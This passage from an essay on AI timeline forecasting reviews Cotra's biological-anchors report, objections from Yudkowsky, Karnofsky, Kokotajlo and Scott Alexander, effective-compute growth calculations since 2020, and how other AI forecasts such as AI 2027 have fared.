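Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks all these forecasts fail for the same reason. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they know very little about the other two. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and others, Yudkowsky compares their approach to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

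Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when a computer could first draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, which may reduce the total number of steps some tasks need.

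This objection doesn't imply that human-level AI is far away. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind as powerful as a human one with less computation than the brain uses. The dialogue includes a forecast he made as a teenager in 1999, which gave 2020 as the most realistic date.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report's main use is to set a soft upper limit on the date. It describes one expensive way to build transformative AI, by training a very large model with known methods. By the time a developer can afford that, someone will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. If there are better methods not yet known, the forecast would therefore be too late, but it would still be useful.

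Karnofsky also thought computation was a better guide than energy. AI had improved steadily as it used more computation, and it had begun to succeed at vision and speech as its computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power use if power use had tracked AI's progress in the same way.

The upper-limit argument is sound if training a large enough model would eventually work. Yudkowsky doubted even that, because he suspected that a brain-sized GPT-3 trained with 2021 methods would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Models have since gone much further, which favours Karnofsky, but developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone.

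The argument also protects the report from only some criticism. Cotra suggested reading the result as a rough central estimate, because shortages of data, safety testing or regulation could delay AI even after the compute became affordable. Transformative AI in 2032 would be compatible with an upper limit of 2052, but would fit much less well with a central estimate of 2052 that gave only a 10% chance before 2031.

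Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that the report's forecast was 30 years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that AI forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years in the future, and a model with so many uncertain inputs can produce almost any date. Karnofsky answered that readers of the report didn't have to accept 30 years. His own median was 40 years, and some people had used the same analysis to reach 15 or less. This reasonably answers the charge that the date was fixed in advance, but it also shows how much the forecast depends on the reader's judgement.

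### Birds and planes

Many people who expect AI to take a long time point to features of the brain that engineers can't reproduce. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that such features are almost no evidence that AI is hard to build.

Even if building transformative AI took only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten human lifetimes, evolution would still have produced the complicated brain we have. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth even more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to die before reproducing. Evolution also tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can find intricate improvements without anyone having to understand them.

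An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If we would see a complicated, efficient brain whether AI was easy or hard to build, seeing one is very little evidence for either.

Kokotajlo's example is powered flight. In the late 1800s a sceptic could have said that nobody knew how birds soared for long distances without flapping, or how they steered. Planes did not need a bird's energy efficiency or its ability to flap, and inventors soon solved the problem of control. An engineer who looked only at the power-to-weight ratio of engines would have made a better forecast. Kokotajlo guessed that powered flight began when this ratio matched that of bird muscle, and then had an assistant collect data on historical engines. The ratio had risen over time, and the Wright brothers flew at around the time it reached that of bird muscle.

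Kokotajlo argues that spare engine power makes a successful aircraft design easier to find, because cruder designs can then work. Some designs would still fail, and he says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine 100 times as powerful. He thinks the Wright brothers were first to fly because of their insight and experiments, but that the decade in which it happened depended on engines. He expects extra parameters and training to make a working AI design easier to find in the same way.

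Flight is only one example, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence for forecasts based on the brain. The engine data were also incomplete, and some of the steam engine figures included the weight of a whole locomotive. A more important difference between flight and AI is that a plane physically can't take off if its engine produces too little power for its weight. Nobody has shown that AI similarly needs as much computation as the brain, and Yudkowsky thinks much less would be enough.

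The argument against appeals to complexity doesn't depend on the engine data and is more convincing. It still allows better objections. For example, someone who thinks AI must learn from as little data as people do has to argue both that transformative AI needs this ability and that developers won't soon find a way to provide it. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument, in which an AI that learned to run a company as slowly as current models learn would make many expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had finished learning.

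### Growth in effective compute since 2020

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks that Cotra was right about most of the hard questions, including the rapid growth in data centre spending, but that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

Alexander relies on a comparison by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Compute itself grew somewhat faster than expected, partly because developers trained their largest models for longer. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved 3-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

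GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range for a transformative model is about 10³⁵. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed to close it is

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀ (yearly growth)

This gives about 22 years (12 / 0.556) at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years (12 / 1.029) at 10.7-fold, which puts the dates at 2042 and 2032, counting from 2020. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises growth to 8.3-fold a year and gives 2033, so that figure accounts for most of the change. A requirement ten times higher would delay the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster.

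The slower rate fits Davidson's median of 2043 but not Cotra's own median of 2052. Cotra's assumptions for the period after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which would take 31 years to cover 12 orders of magnitude, giving 2051. This close match to her median is partly luck, because she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later on. But it suggests that 3.6-fold is too high as a summary of her long-run forecast, and that she underestimated growth by even more than Alexander says.

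Cotra had warned readers about the weakest input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which looked at six image-recognition models. By 2019, matching the performance of AlexNet, a model from 2012, took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

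She then assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers can aim directly at a clear test such as image recognition but not at a transformative model that nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, effective compute would have grown only about 4.7-fold a year, and the 12 orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years.

The figure for actual growth in effective compute is also an estimate. It assumes that algorithms improved threefold a year, which is close to the estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but other methods give much higher rates. If algorithms improved fivefold a year, effective compute grew 18-fold a year, and the same calculation gives a date of 2030.

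None of this shows when transformative AI will arrive. GeneSweep's organisers could settle the bets with a gene count, but 2052 is still far off, so for now critics can test only the inputs to Cotra's forecast. The corrected date also assumes that transformative AI requires roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, and critics can't use the growth data to test that assumption.

### Whether the anchors mattered

Alexander argues that the strange anchors made little difference because the highest and lowest cancelled out. The average was close to the most plausible anchor, a brain-like model with a horizon of hours to days, so using that anchor alone barely changes the result.

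That is true of the average, but the anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, more than the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's central requirement. The table shows how long effective compute would take to reach each median, starting from GPT-3 and growing at a constant rate.

| Anchor | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 16 | 9 |
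| Genome | 18 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

At the slower rate, moving from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor changes the date by 23 years, while correcting the growth rate changes the central date by only 10. Assuming constant growth also understates the effect of the highest anchors, since growth in spending and hardware would reach limits long before 10⁴¹ FLOP. Karnofsky noted that in Cotra's model, which includes such limits, the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

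The anchors cancelled out because of the weights Cotra chose by judgement. Someone else might have spread 85% of the probability evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the evolution anchor. That would put about 24% on a requirement below 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with the 5% Cotra gave the lifetime anchor, and make early dates much more likely.

Alexander also thinks recent results rule out the shortest horizon. METR's tests show that AI agents can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and many that take hours, but they have not transformed the world. However, METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's measures how much experience a model needs in training before anyone can tell whether a change has helped. Developers train language models largely to predict the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and those models can now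 do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests short training horizons can be enough for long tasks.

A critic of Alexander's review objected more strongly to the idea that the extremes cancel out. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, and what individual nematodes compute has no obvious relevance to how humans evolved. The critic compared the report to an economic forecast whose low estimate assumes the Second Coming of Christ and whose high estimate assumes a visit from generous aliens. Even if those extremes balanced, a prime minister who received the forecast would also doubt the middle of its range.

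The comparison is a weak objection to using the evolution anchor as an upper limit. If people can search for a good design at least as efficiently as evolution did, evolution's total computation is enough, whichever animals performed it. The comparison is a stronger objection to using the anchor in a weighted average, which treats an extremely loose limit as a possible value for the computation required.

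The same critic explained when rough estimates of this sort tend to work. Suppose someone multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

So five rough guesses can give an answer within a factor of five. Cotra's inputs were much less certain than those guesses. The horizon alone could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, so we can't expect errors in the other inputs to offset a bad guess about it.

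David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, found a different problem, which Alexander repeats in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that the technology of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons of technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040.

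The penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude is small, since either rate of growth would offset it in less than five years. But Cotra's model starts from the algorithms of 2020 and adds algorithmic progress from that year on. If the penalty doesn't describe the algorithms of any particular year, the starting date is arbitrary. Moving that date by 20 years changes the requirement by 2.3 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, and by 9.5 at threefold a year.

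Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes the starting point matter more. This weakens Alexander's conclusion that correcting one number would have made the forecast nearly right. A corrected growth rate gives a date that many people now find plausible, but the brain comparisons don't show how far AI was from the goal in 2020.

### How other AI forecasts fared

Like Cotra, other forecasters expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

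In March 2025, Todd argued that human-level AI was a serious possibility by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. He expected the main drivers of progress, including training on text and using extra computation when answering, to keep working, and so far they have. But like most of the other forecasters, he underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued.

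These forecasts covered a short period and most weren't based on the brain, so they can't show whether brain-based methods do better or worse than others. But they make it less likely that Cotra's slow growth rate came from something specific to biological anchors.

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. With data up to July, they raised that figure to about 75%.
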